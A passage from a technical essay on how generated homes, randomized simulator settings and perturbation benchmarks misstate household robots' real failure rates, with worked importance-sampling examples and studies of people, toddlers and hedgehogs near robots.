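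SceneBloom's rooms are the closest to real ones, but they are still much further from real rooms than real rooms are from each other. Each system contributed ten bedrooms, ten dining rooms and ten living rooms. The comparison leaves out kitchens, small objects, and the size and orientation of the furniture, so a pan handle could not affect the result.

Even a distance near zero would be little evidence that the generator gets rare situations right. Say 1% of real living rooms have an extension lead across the doorway, no generated room does, and the two sets otherwise agree exactly. The squared discrepancy between the sets is then 0.01² times that between rooms with a lead and rooms without, so it is at most 0.0002. Held-out real rooms scored 0.014 against Scan2CAD, 70 times as much, so a comparison like this one could not detect the difference. If the robot trips over one lead in ten, its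 real failure rate from leads is 1 in 1,000, but the estimate from generated rooms is zero.

Realistic looks are even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o score each room for realism from a top-down view and a list of its objects. Such a score can show that a room could exist, but it doesn't measure how often such rooms occur, so a program that drew the same convincing living room 10,000 times would score very well.

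Another of their measurements shows that a generator can come first on layout and still be far off on something that matters to a robot. They counted how often a robot looking for an object would still not see it after turning a full circle on the spot. This happened in 0.8% of episodes in SceneBloom's rooms and 58.9% in scans of real homes. Much of the difference comes from comparing single rooms with whole homes, but a tester who used the single rooms would greatly underestimate how often a robot gives up a search.

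### The same furniture, shuffled

Liu and colleagues also trained navigation policies in different kinds of homes and tested them on finding objects in 36 scanned real homes. In one version, they took SceneBloom's houses and moved the floor furniture to random positions and angles within the same rooms. Each shuffled room has the same objects as the original, so any check that only counts objects would give the same result for both.

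| Training homes | Success rate in real scans |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 29.7% |
| Shuffled SceneBloom houses | 32.9% |
| Real scans | 33.0% |
| SceneBloom houses | 35.3% |

These are averages over sets of 40, 80 and 120 training homes. Shuffling removed all of SceneBloom's lead over real scans, but only about 43% of its gain over the untrained policy. With 1,000 test episodes, each rate is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points, though SceneBloom led at every size of training set. Shuffling the furniture also often cut the floor into separate pieces. In the sets of 80, the largest connected piece covered 86.7% of the walkable area in the shuffled houses, against 98.4% in the originals. Blocked paths may account for some of the lost gain.

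The experiment gives testers reason to be cautious about correcting generated homes by matching their object counts. Doing so leaves the objects' positions as they were, and those positions affect what a robot can see and reach.

### Reweighting generated rooms to match real clutter

A tester may still want to correct the counts, since they are among the few things that anyone has measured. Suppose a generator has produced 10,000 kitchens, and a survey shows how many loose items real worktops hold. The tester can weight the kitchens as survey researchers weight homes to match a census. With invented shares:

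| Items on the worktop | Generated kitchens | Real kitchens | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 60% | 15% | 0.25 |
| 6–15 | 35% | 45% | 1.3 |
| 16–30 | 4.9% | 30% | 6.1 |
| More than 30 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

The weighted kitchens match the survey exactly, but their effective sample size is only about 800, mostly because the ten generated kitchens in the last row have to represent a tenth of all real ones. If the robot knocks something off in 1 out of 100 attempts on worktops that crowded, these kitchens should add 10 failures per 10,000 episodes to the overall rate. With one episode in each of the ten, there is about a 90% chance that none fails and the estimate misses this contribution entirely. If one does fail, it adds 100 per 10,000, ten times too many.

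The weights quickly become more uneven as the distributions move apart. ProcTHOR averages 0.82 objects per square metre and LIVIN averages 3.70. If density followed a normal distribution in both, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the averages would be 4.8 standard deviations apart and the average squared weight would be e^23, about 10 billion. Of 10,000 generated rooms, the five most crowded would typically have about 70% of the total weight.

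If the generator accepts a clutter setting, the tester can avoid this by asking for 2,500 kitchens in each group. The weights then run from 0.4 to 1.8, the effective sample size is about 7,700, and the most crowded group should produce about 25 failures. If the generator cannot build a kind of room at all, such as a blocked hallway in ProcTHOR, the weight would have to be infinite, and the tester has to change the generator.

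Good weights on clutter also leave everything else as the generator made it. In effect, the tester is using the distribution

$$p'(x) = p_{\text{real}}(c)\;p_g(x \mid c)$$

where c is the amount of clutter in scene x and p_g is the generator's distribution. Suppose that the generator leaves 5% of pan handles over the edge at every level of clutter. Real cooks do the same in most kitchens, but on the most crowded worktops they leave 25% over the edge because there is no room to turn them. The true share is 7%, and the reweighted kitchens will still give 5%. To correct this, the tester would need to know how handles and clutter go together in real homes, which takes more data than a survey of clutter alone.

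### The case for generated homes

Researchers have good reasons to use these generators. HM3D, one of the larger sets of scanned homes, contains 1,000 homes in which nothing moves. ProcTHOR generated 10,000 homes in an hour, with doors that open and objects that a robot can pick up. Without importance sampling, it takes about a million test episodes to estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes with a 10% relative standard error. No set of recorded homes could supply that many different scenes. Testing in generated homes also doesn't invade any resident's privacy.

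Controlling what a generator produces is as useful as producing many homes. When Liu and colleagues saw that too few objects were hidden in their generated rooms, they had SceneBloom add a zone of tall wardrobes to each room. The share of episodes in which the object stayed hidden after a full turn rose from 0.8% to 16.4%, compared with 58.9% in real scans. A tester with a measured target can adjust a generator towards it in the same way, one feature at a time, which isn't possible with recorded homes.

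Generated homes also suit comparisons, because a developer can run two policies through exactly the same houses. How well the results carry over to real homes is less certain. Deitke and colleagues trained four versions of a navigation model, on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generated houses, until each succeeded 80% of the time during training. In rooms designed by artists, success rose with each increase in training houses, from 28.7% to 64.9%. In HM3D's scans of real homes, the version trained on 100 houses did best at 10.4%, followed by the one trained on 10,000 at 9.7%, while the one trained on 1,000 reached only 4.65%. A developer who relied on the designed rooms would have chosen a version close to the best for the scans, but would have ranked the middle two in the wrong order. The frequencies of arrangements can explain only part of the drop in success rates, because the scans also look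 different from the generated houses and are often larger.

The strongest argument for using a generator as a base distribution may be that people can inspect it. A rule-based generator has the figure for how often handles protrude in its code, whereas an expert's sense of it stays in the expert's head. If a tester publishes the code and the inputs, weight and outcome of every run, others can replace the 5% with their own figure and reweight the runs, as in the mug example. A generator that relies on a language or image model is harder to inspect because no line of its code contains the 5%.

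## Checking whether test ranges have been taken for real frequencies

Many robot tests don't generate whole homes but vary a few simulator settings, such as an object's friction or the brightness of the light, each within a fixed range. Drawing settings from ranges comes from domain randomization, a training technique that doesn't need the settings to occur as often as they do in reality. So the success rate averaged over those ranges isn't necessarily an estimate for real use, though it looks like one.

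### What domain randomization was for

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on simulated images to locate objects in real ones. Their simulator looked little like their laboratory, and they made it more varied rather than more realistic. They put up to ten extra objects on the table, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and covered surfaces with random colours, gradients or checker patterns. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the network might handle real images as one more variation. On 480 webcam images, the networks located cubes, cones and other simple shapes with an average error of about 1.5 cm.

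Training on tables with random checker patterns did no harm, although few real tables have them. Tobin and colleagues write that physically plausible textures and lighting "are not needed". A training range should include the real conditions, but it can also include many others. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) says that developers often use domain randomization when the target environment is unknown, with ranges meant to cover real variability. Later methods also chose their distributions for the effect on training. One of them, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), makes the simulated environments steadily harder.

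A policy trained this way learns to do well on average over the ranges. After training, a developer can run the finished policy on the same settings and compute

$$P_{\text{box}}(F) = \sum_x b(x)\,P(F \mid x)$$

where b(x) is the probability that the test software draws setting x. The result is correct for the box, meaning the set of ranges and the rule for drawing from them, but b(x) has taken the place of p(x), as a uniform distribution did in the banana test by He and colleagues.

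### One controller, four success rates

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) proposes a pre-deployment test for industrial robots that varies many of the same settings as domain randomization. The paper illustrates the problem well because it gives its ranges and counts, but it isn't an authority on failure rates. In the simulation, a Franka arm follows a script to pick up an object and put it down. Eight things vary: the object's friction, mass, size, shape and centre of mass, the error in the arm's joint positions, the number of obstacles, and where the object lies. A kitchen test would vary most of these too.

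| Test of a scripted controller | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | 10,000 | 33.3% |
| Narrower box | 10,000 | 63.9% |
| Both boxes pooled | 20,000 | 48.6% |
| Fixed suite of 68 scenarios | 68 | 100% |

Kim's deployment check includes a required success rate of at least 92%. A scripted controller meets that requirement on the fixed suite but falls far short of it in either box.

The narrower box has a higher success rate largely because of how Kim chose it. Kim divided the range of each continuous setting into ten bins and kept those where the controller had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Only 0.35% of the settings in the full box had success rates of 70% or more, so this rule probably removed mostly hard cases. Kim also placed 30% of the new runs in a difficult corner, with heavy, slippery objects. This is a sensible way to learn where the controller starts to fail, but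 the resulting rate depends on the selection rule.

The 48.6% also depends on how Kim divided the runs between the two boxes. Each box got 10,000 runs, so the pooled rate is the plain average of the other two rates. If the narrower box had got 40,000, the pooled rate would have been about 58% for the same controller and boxes. Kim pooled the runs to train a statistical model that predicts failures, and a nearly even mix of successes and failures is useful for that, but the pooled rate is not the controller's success rate in any workplace.

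In the narrower box, Kim required at least one obstacle "to reflect realistic deployment conditions". The paper cites no data on how often real workplaces have obstacles or how often the other settings occur. It also gives no source for the claim, in an appendix, that most industrial objects have a friction coefficient between 0.05 and 0.40. The obstacle rule may not have mattered much, since the number of obstacles had no significant effect on failure in Kim's risk model.

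The test ranges also affect comparisons between robots. A different arm, the UR5e, scored 74.3%, but Kim tested it with half the maximum joint error, at most three obstacles instead of five, and no variation in friction, size or shape. Its objects could weigh up to 3 kg instead of 2 kg. Kim lists the smaller set of variables as one reason for the higher score, but these runs don't show how much of the gap it explains.

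### Uniform on which scale?

Kim drew friction coefficients between 0.05 and 1.2. A coefficient of 0.05 is very slippery, and 1.2 grips like rubber. The paper calls the sampling uniform, but for friction and mass it is uniform in the logarithm, so that each doubling of the coefficient gets an equal share of the runs. The chance of drawing a coefficient below 0.2 is then

$$\frac{\ln(0.2/0.05)}{\ln(1.2/0.05)} \approx 0.44$$

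With draws that are uniform in the coefficient itself, it is

$$\frac{0.2-0.05}{1.2-0.05} \approx 0.13$$

A policy that dropped every object below 0.2 and no others would fail 44% of the time in one test and 13% in the other, although both tests have the same bounds and could accurately be called uniform.

Kim's data give a more realistic comparison. Kim fitted a formula for the chance of success at a given friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

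$$\ln\frac{P(S)}{1-P(S)} = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m$$

Averaging the formula over the box, with mass drawn log-uniformly as Kim did, gives a success rate of about 36% if friction is also drawn log-uniformly and about 53% if the friction coefficient is drawn uniformly. The first figure is close to the 33.3% that Kim observed. The formula is rough, but the choice of scale for friction alone changes the result by 17 points, which is more than many of the differences between policies that papers report.

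The lower bound also matters a great deal on the logarithmic scale, where starting the range at 0.01 instead of 0.05 raises the share of draws below 0.2 from 44% to 63%. The same change on the ordinary scale raises it from 13% to 16%. Neither scale is better justified as a description of a kitchen, where the mix of dry mugs, wet glasses and greasy pans depends on what people cook and when they wash up.

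Kim also drew each setting independently of the others, so some of the sampled objects are impossible. An object 2 cm across can weigh 2 kg. A solid cube of that size and mass would have a density of 250 grams per cubic centimetre, about eleven times that of osmium, the densest natural element. If every object were a solid cube, roughly one draw in eight from the full box would be denser than lead. In Kim's risk model, failures become more likely as mass rises and less likely as size rises, so small, heavy objects probably lower the controller's score. Kim acknowledges that larger objects tend to be heavier in reality.

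The mix of masses also affects the advice to users. Kim recommends a friction coefficient above 0.49, where the pooled runs succeed half the time. By the fitted formula, the success rate reaches half at 0.43 for a 100 g object and at 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (The paper prints 0.62 for 1 kg, which does not follow from its own formula.) The 0.49 threshold therefore reflects the mix of masses in the box, and a robot that mostly carried full saucepans would need a higher one.

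### What perturbation benchmarks treat as normal

In the standard version of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, a policy is tested with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds it saw in training, and only the starting positions change slightly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores above 90% on this test mostly reflect memorization. They changed the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and backgrounds, and in some of these tests policies that had scored above 90% fell to 0%.

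The researchers' normal case is a near-copy of a training task. The changed cases must differ from it by an amount between a minimum and a maximum that the researchers chose. Homes produce near-copies, large changes, and the small changes that the minimum excludes. The most useful result for a tester is a curve of success against how far an object has moved. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Anyone who measured how far objects in homes lie from their positions in the training data could combine that distribution with the curve.

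Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus*, a larger benchmark of 10,030 variants in seven categories. They moved the camera to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance, turned it by 2° to 10°, and drew extra objects from a set of 416. They then filtered and balanced the variants and sorted them into five difficulty levels by how well four existing policies did on them. The benchmark resembles a proposal distribution without importance weights, so it is good at exposing failures but does not give a failure rate for any home.

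The total score depends on the share of variants in each category. Fei and colleagues' results show how much this can matter for two policies, π0-FAST (a variant of π0) and a version of OpenVLA that uses only a fixed camera, with none on the wrist.

| What changed | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.6% | 38.7% |
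| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| Lighting | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Background | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Image noise | 74.4% | 49.9% |
| Object layout | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Total | 61.6% | 55.8% |

π0-FAST has the higher total score, but the second policy does better in five of the seven categories. If a household's robot always parks in the same spot and its camera never shifts, one category doesn't apply. The order then reverses, with a plain average over the other six categories of 62.0% for π0-FAST and 66.6% for the second policy. The second policy also scored higher with nothing changed, 95.3% to 85.5%.

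*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO rules and takes the plain mean over changes to objects, positions, wording and tasks, as if each were equally common. *RoboSeed* (2026) counts every LIBERO-Plus variant once, so rewritten instructions, which make up 15% of the variants, get 15% of the weight. It reports that a policy called ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on the standard test to 80.03%, and warns that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. *LoopVLA* (2026) more loosely presents LIBERO-Plus averages as a measure of "reliability under realistic variations", and *See What Matters* (2026) calls the changes "realistic distribution shifts". Each change may well be realistic in the sense that it could happen, but that doesn't make the average a measure of reliability in use.

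An assumption about frequency can also sit inside a formula. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes and asked how often each change was present among the successful episodes. Applied to a single change, their formula is

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{s_1}{s_0 + s_1}$$

where s₁ is the success rate with the change and s₀ the rate without it. This is right only if the change occurs in exactly half of all episodes. One policy succeeded 59.7% of the time with the camera moved and 97.1% without, so the formula puts the moved camera in 38% of successes. If the camera had moved in 5% of episodes, the true figure would be about 3%.

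The paper's main finding is that two changes together hurt the policy more than their separate effects would predict. The direction of this result is the same however often each change occurs, provided the two occur independently. The finding also means that a tester can't work out the success rate in a dim and cluttered kitchen from one test in dim light and another with clutter.

### What "nominal" means in red teaming

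Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions that make a system fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much a change in conditions will lower a robot's success rate without running the robot in those conditions. They edit images from the robot's cameras, for example to add a person or turn the table blue, and measure how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image lies from its representations of familiar images. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that fall within a threshold distance, which they set so that the method reproduces the known success rate on unedited images. Across twelve changes and more than 500 real trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

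The paper defines a nominal distribution that covers normal variation in objects, lighting, backgrounds and tasks, but does not assume this distribution is known. It uses a set of recorded images instead. In the experiment, those images came from a laboratory with fixed lighting, a pink table and a collection of blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit. A reader who knows "nominal" as another word for the base distribution could mistake the nominal success rate of about 65% for an estimate of performance in use. That rate describes grasping on the pink table, and because it comes from 30 trials per policy, the true rate even there could be between about 45% and 80%.

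The method gives a success rate for each change but does not estimate how often the change occurs. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. If 5% of kitchens had worktops that far from the training height, and nothing else differed, the average success rate would be about 62%. If half did, it would be about 37%. Worktop height is one of the few household variables whose frequencies are easy to collect, since measuring it takes only a tape measure.

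Other papers define normal conditions differently. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an object layout as shifted if the objects start outside the box they occupied in the training data. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an object's original shape as the nominal case. Its program bends the shape, keeps the versions that make a policy fail most, and searches again from those. On a real arm, one of the resulting shapes cut success from 90% to 22.5%. Because the search tries to find the worst plausible shape, the 22.5% is a success rate conditional on that shape, and the number of bad shapes found mostly reflects how long the program ran.

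### A checklist for reading robot papers

Testing a robot across chosen ranges of settings is a good way to look for weaknesses, and a paper can show all five of the signs below and still be sound. The signs matter when the paper, or someone quoting it, presents the average over those ranges as a rate for real use.

1. The bounds are round numbers. Someone probably picked a mass range of 0.05 to 2.0 kg and did not measure it. The repair is to name the box wherever the rate appears, as in "33.3% over friction 0.05 to 1.2 and mass 0.05 to 2 kg", and to recompute the average from the recorded runs with narrower bounds. If it changes a lot, the rate depends mainly on the bounds.

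2. The draws are uniform. The reader should check which scale they are uniform on, and the paper should give the average on at least one other scale. This takes no new runs. To turn Kim's friction draws into ordinary uniform ones, a tester would multiply each run by 2.76μ, which gives weights between 0.14 and 3.3.

3. The factors are independent. A quick check is to combine the extreme values and ask whether such an object or room could exist. The repair is to draw linked factors together, for instance by choosing a material and a size and calculating the mass. Where two changes often occur together in homes, such as poor light and a crowded worktop in the evening, the test should include the combination.

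4. The total pools runs from different boxes. The paper should report each box separately. If it needs a single figure, it can choose one base distribution and reweight every run to it, treating the mixture of boxes as the proposal distribution. For Kim's 20,000 runs, with the full box as the base distribution, this should give back roughly 33%.

5. The frequencies have no source. Words such as "realistic", "typical" and "representative" should lead to a dataset, a survey or a named expert's estimate. If they don't, the paper can still report the rate for each condition, as *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) does for the seven LIBERO-Plus categories, from 66.0% with a changed starting pose to 98.3% with changed lighting. Publishing the settings and outcome of every run is better still, because others can then reweight them.

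## Modelling the people, children and pets around the robot

The test ranges in these papers cover friction, lighting, camera angles and object positions, but rarely people. Zhou, Zong and colleagues point out in *HARP-Bench* (2026) that the robot is the only thing that changes the workspace in most manipulation benchmarks. Yet many of the worst failures, such as the burns in the hob example, can only happen when somebody is nearby. A tester therefore needs to know how often people, children and pets do different things, and these frequencies are harder to get than those for pans.

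### Why a record made without a robot falls short

A pan handle has to be measured only once, when the task starts, but a cook's hand keeps moving, and each position depends on the last. To weight an episode, a tester needs the probability of each hand movement, which also depends on where the robot's arm is, how fast it is moving and what it did last time. Video from a kitchen without a robot can show how often cooks reach across the hob, but not how often they would reach past a moving arm. Some would wait for the arm to finish, and some would lunge to save a pan.

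This also weakens the rule that a policy with fewer failures in every situation is better under any distribution of situations, because the rule assumes that people behave the same way around both policies. Suppose policy A stops whenever someone comes close, and people lose patience and reach past it in 3 episodes out of 100. Policy B keeps working, and people reach in during 1 episode out of 100. A hits the person's hand in 1 of every 1,000 episodes with a reach, and B in 2 of every 1,000. Per million episodes, A hits 30 hands and B hits 20, although A is safer in each situation.

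People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a robot. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and made 149 visits over six months. Two weeks in, most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of activities, but by the last visit hardly any did. One participant ticked 10 of the 11 activities at two weeks and none at the end, not even cleaning. The researchers had planned for people to log their own use, but gave up when only one person in the first four households did so. Later, people struggled to describe their routines. One said she no longer kept track of the Roomba, just as she did not keep track of her fridge.

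In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues repeated the study in nine Swiss households with 30 people, half of them children. They classed three households as adopters, four as users and two as rejecters. A family with an 18-month-old rejected the robot, while a family with three children aged five and under and a cat adopted it. Nine homes are too few to explain the difference. The share of homes that stop using their robot still affects any yearly rate of harm, because a robot that has been put away harms nobody. Fink and colleagues also warn that people filling in a cleaning diary may clean more than usual. Monash University's *home helper robots* describes a planned study of about 18 Australian households, some with young children, that will follow newer robots for three to five months.

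### What existing records supply

Time-use surveys are the best source for who is at home and when. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people aged 15 and over to go through a single day, activity by activity, and say who was with them. A tester could use these diaries to estimate how often a child is present while a parent cooks. The survey records that people were at home but not which room they were in, so the tester has to assume that someone who was cooking was in the kitchen. Young children are recorded only as companions of the people interviewed, and the diaries don't show where anyone's hands were.

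Smart-home recordings have finer time resolution but no more detail about what people's hands are doing. A light switch or motion sensor shows that somebody entered the room, and a kettle's power draw shows that somebody is probably making tea, but none of these shows whether the cat is on the worktop.

Injury records count harm but not the hours in which it could have happened. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*, the Austrian road-safety board puts hospital treatments for injuries from lawn mowers of all kinds at about 920 a year. For robotic mowers it has individual cases from press monitoring, including a three-month-old with a hand injury in 2025 and an 11-month-old with a foot injury in 2024. Kleine Zeitung's *Bub in Kärnten von Rasenmäher-Roboter schwer verletzt*, which seems to describe the 2024 case, reports that the boy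 was crawling in the garden when the mower caught him and that surgeons operated for two hours.

Suppose that Austria has 200,000 robotic mowers, that each runs 500 hours a year, and that they injure one infant a year. That is one injury per 100 million mower hours. If an infant is on the lawn for 1 in 10,000 of those hours, the rate is one injury per 10,000 hours with an infant present. If an infant is there for 1 in 100, the rate is one per million. The same injury count is therefore compatible with a mower that is very dangerous to infants and with one that is a hundred times safer.

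The count also reflects precautions that owners already take. The board advises running a mower only when children are at school or otherwise out of the garden, and the Austrian animal-welfare association advises against running it between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., when hedgehogs are about. An owner who follows both can run the mower mostly during school hours. A kitchen robot has no such quiet period, because people want the hob wiped around mealtimes.

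Few studies have directly observed small children near robots. In *Baby-Robot Interaction*, Sandoval, Park and Neumann (2025) analysed 34 YouTube videos of babies, most of them 4 to 12 months old, with robot cleaners at home. Some babies reacted badly to the robot, and the researchers worry about noise and about children falling off it. The videos are useful for a proposal distribution because they show things a tester might not think of staging, but useless for a base distribution because parents upload the funny moments. Researchers have studied older children more, but often in classrooms. One study listed in *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) involved 59 British pupils aged seven and eight who spent five minutes at a time on maths and the Stone Age with a small humanoid.

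### Hedgehogs and robotic mowers

Some of the most careful tests of how living things react to a household machine used hedgehogs. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) drove a mower without blades towards 50 live hedgehogs, twice each in immediate succession. They placed each hedgehog facing the mower with its head tucked in. It stayed that way in 43 of the 100 encounters, ran in 15, and curled up in one. Adults were more cautious than juveniles, and the group as a whole was more cautious the second time, so the distribution of behaviour shifted after a single encounter.

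The animal-welfare association says that hedgehogs do not flee from danger but roll into a ball. A tester who modelled them that way would have got the most common reaction wrong, at least at the distances tested. The researchers stopped the mower half a metre away, or a metre for the first ten animals. At 38 cm a second, the mower would have taken another 1.3 seconds to cover the last half metre, and more of the hedgehogs might have curled up in that time.

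In a companion study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023), the same group tested 19 mower models on dead hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 g. They scored each trial from 0 (the mower turned away without touching the animal) to 4 (the mower injured it). Some models injured the animals and others only nudged them. A mower turned away before contact only once, and it did not do so when the researchers repeated the trial. The risk of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, while its pose made little difference.

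The group designed a pass/fail test from these results, with two sizes of dummy and 60 trials for each, split equally between three poses. One injury fails the mower, and a mower that does no more than nudge or flip the dummy earns a "safe for hedgehogs" label. The test doesn't require knowing how often mowers meet hedgehogs, and the group's earlier study of 18 mowers, *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, states that it cannot comment on how likely encounters are. But 60 trials without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to about 5% per encounter, at 95% confidence, so the number of hedgehogs hurt by mowers that pass would still depend on how often they meet.

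### Simulated residents

Simulation lets a tester watch people and a robot together before any robot has entered a home. Several recent programs generate household routines, and each needs a source for its frequencies. *S5-HES Agent* (2026) uses an assumed schedule with random variation to decide whether each resident is at home. It then moves residents between 16 activities, such as sleeping and cooking, with probabilities that depend on the current activity and the time of day. Residents can be adults, teenagers, children, elderly people or pets, and their attributes include working hours and a score for tech-savviness. These attributes don't suit pets, but that does no harm in simulating smart devices, which is the program's purpose.

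Other programs use a language model to play the resident. *Simulating the Resident* (2026) starts from a type of job, such as office worker or shift worker, and a type of household. *Realistic Synthetic Household Data Generation at Scale* (2026) also includes the robot's capabilities in the model's input, so the generated routine can depend on which robot the household has.

*COOPERA* (2025) generated ten residents from synthetic personality profiles. *PACT* (2026), which uses the same method, compared simulated residents' intentions with those of real participants over several days. Residents with matching profiles came closer to the real people than generic prompts or mismatched profiles did. The comparison measures similarity of meaning, so it is a reasonable check on whether a resident's intentions are plausible, but not on how often they occur.

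In *COOPERA*, the frequency of unusual wishes depends partly on the language model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are and is set to 0.7. If a model choosing between an ordinary behaviour and an odd one gave the odd one a 1% chance at temperature 1, it would give it about a 0.14% chance at 0.7. In this example, lowering the temperature to make the conversation more sensible would also make the odd behaviour about seven times rarer.

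*Virtual Community* (2025) animates its people with over 2,000 stock motion clips. Unlike real toddlers, they stop moving when the system detects a possible collision. Zhou and colleagues adapted that system for HARP-Bench, which focuses on collisions. Each of its 37 tasks puts a person at the robot's table. The person may hand something over, do part of the job, take away an object the robot needs, or do unrelated work. Some interruptions start when the gripper comes near a particular object.

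Each policy ran 100 episodes per task. The most successful of the four learned policies, π0, completed 19% of them. ACT, a smaller network trained by imitation, completed 10% but had the lowest collision rate, touching the person in 10.2% of episodes. These rates don't describe a home, because in these episodes the person is always there and the interruptions come at awkward moments. If people came that close in 1 kitchen episode out of 100 and nothing else changed, ACT's collision rate would be about 1 in 1,000. Zhou and colleagues scripted the people's actions so that every policy faced the same events, and left people who adapt to the robot for future work. In one family of tasks, training a real robot on their simulated demonstrations made it better at working with a person who did part of the job, but not with one who interrupted.

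### A household with a hidden cause

Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, built a simulator that gets closer to the way real households vary. Its homes have two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects, which the residents move 106 to 213 times a day. Every day has a hidden situation that selects what the residents do. Whenever somebody puts an object down, the program runs through the same list in order:

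1. a rule for a special event, if one is under way;
2. tidying up;
3. where things go when someone arrives home;
4. where things go during the current activity;
5. another spot, if something blocks the intended one;
6. a random whim.

The special event is an illness, which removes 35 activities from one resident's day, adds nine others and brings in eight new placement rules. In one household, a glass that is normally never on the bedroom nightstand is there for 90% of the working day during the illness. The illness causes many objects to move together, and a model that multiplies the frequencies of separate placements would miss this.

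Wang and Srivastava used the simulator to test how a robot should remember where things are. The robot had to find objects without being told about the illness. Before the illness, the better methods chose the right room first for more than 80% of the objects that would later move. On the first sick day, they did so for about a third. In three households simulated for 50 days, the illness came back, and methods that kept every past sighting lost about half as much accuracy the second time. A learning robot's conditional failure rate therefore depends on the home's history as well as the current situation.

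A tester can easily apply importance sampling to the hidden situation, because it is one number per day. The 50-day runs contain 20 sick days, or 40%. A resident who is ill for ten days a year is sick on 2.7% of days, so each sick day in the test would get a weight of about 0.07 and each normal day about 1.6. If a robot fails in 1 in 10,000 episodes on normal days and 50 in 10,000 on sick days, its unweighted failure rate is about 21 in 10,000 and its weighted rate is 2.3 in 10,000. Statistics on sick leave could supply the 2.7%, but the researchers wrote the placement rules themselves. The residents' actions are also all fixed before the robot starts, so they never react to it. The simulator is therefore suitable for testing whether a robot can find a lost mug, but not for estimating collisions.

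### How often a toddler reaches for the gripper

Since no recording shows toddlers around a robot arm, a tester would have to multiply several factors:

$$\text{injuries per home per year} = T \times s \times r \times g \times k$$

T is the robot's operating hours, s is the share of those hours with the toddler within reach, r is how many things the toddler touches per hour, g is the share of those touches that land on the gripper, and k is the chance that such a touch injures the child.

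Only r has been measured in published studies. In *Where Children Play*, toddlers in public play areas in Haiti touched objects on the ground 19 times an hour. *A Longitudinal Study of Preterm Infants at 12 and 30 Months* reports 4.15 bouts of handling objects per minute, or 249 an hour, for 20 infants at 12 months, in recordings of five to seven minutes. The first figure leaves out everything above ground level, and the second is for a child with a parent and a supply of things to handle. A tester can measure k with a dummy hand, and 3,000 trials without an injury would put it below 1 in 1,000.

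| Factor | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, operating hours a year | 730 | 730 | Guessed: two hours a day |
| s, share with the toddler in reach | 0.1% | 5% | Guessed |
| r, touches per hour | 19 | 249 | Measured, but not near a robot |
| g, share that land on the gripper | 0.1% | 10% | Guessed |
| k, chance of injury per touch | 0.1% | 0.1% | Measurable; this value is invented |
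| Injuries per home per year | 0.000014 | 0.91 | |

Across 10,000 homes with a toddler, this is between one injury in seven years and about 9,000 a year. The high estimate is 65,000 times the low one. Uncertainty in the two guesses, s and g, contributes a factor of 5,000, and uncertainty in r contributes a factor of 13.

The high end could not last, because parents would get rid of the robot or keep the child out of the kitchen long before the year was over. The factors also depend on one another. Suppose half of all toddlers avoid the robot and have low values of s and g, while the other half love it and have high values of both. Multiplying the average s by the average g then gives about half the true figure. The robot's design also affects s, which would be much larger for any robot that moves from room to room to be near people, like the one described in *developing autonomous behaviors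 for a consumer robot*.

Researchers could narrow the estimate of g with a fairly small study. *Development of General Exposure Factors for Risk Assessment in Korean Children* used hour-long videos of children at home to count how often they put their hands and objects in their mouths. Researchers could film toddlers in the same way with a harmless mock arm in the room. If 20 toddlers spent an hour each near the arm and made 1,000 touches between them, none of them on the arm, g would probably be below about 0.3%, though touches by the same child are not independent. The arm would also still be new to the children during that hour, and Sung and colleagues' findings from households suggest that interest fades.

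### Modelling behaviour or assuming the worst

The alternative is to require the robot to be safe against the worst behaviour anyone thinks plausible, without estimating how often it happens, as the hedgehog test does. This suits severe harms that only a few actions can cause. Using the guesses in the table, a robot that froze whenever a toddler was within reach would lose between 44 minutes and 37 hours of work a year. The uncertainty that ruins the injury estimate hardly affects the decision to freeze, since even 37 hours is only 5% of the robot's working time.

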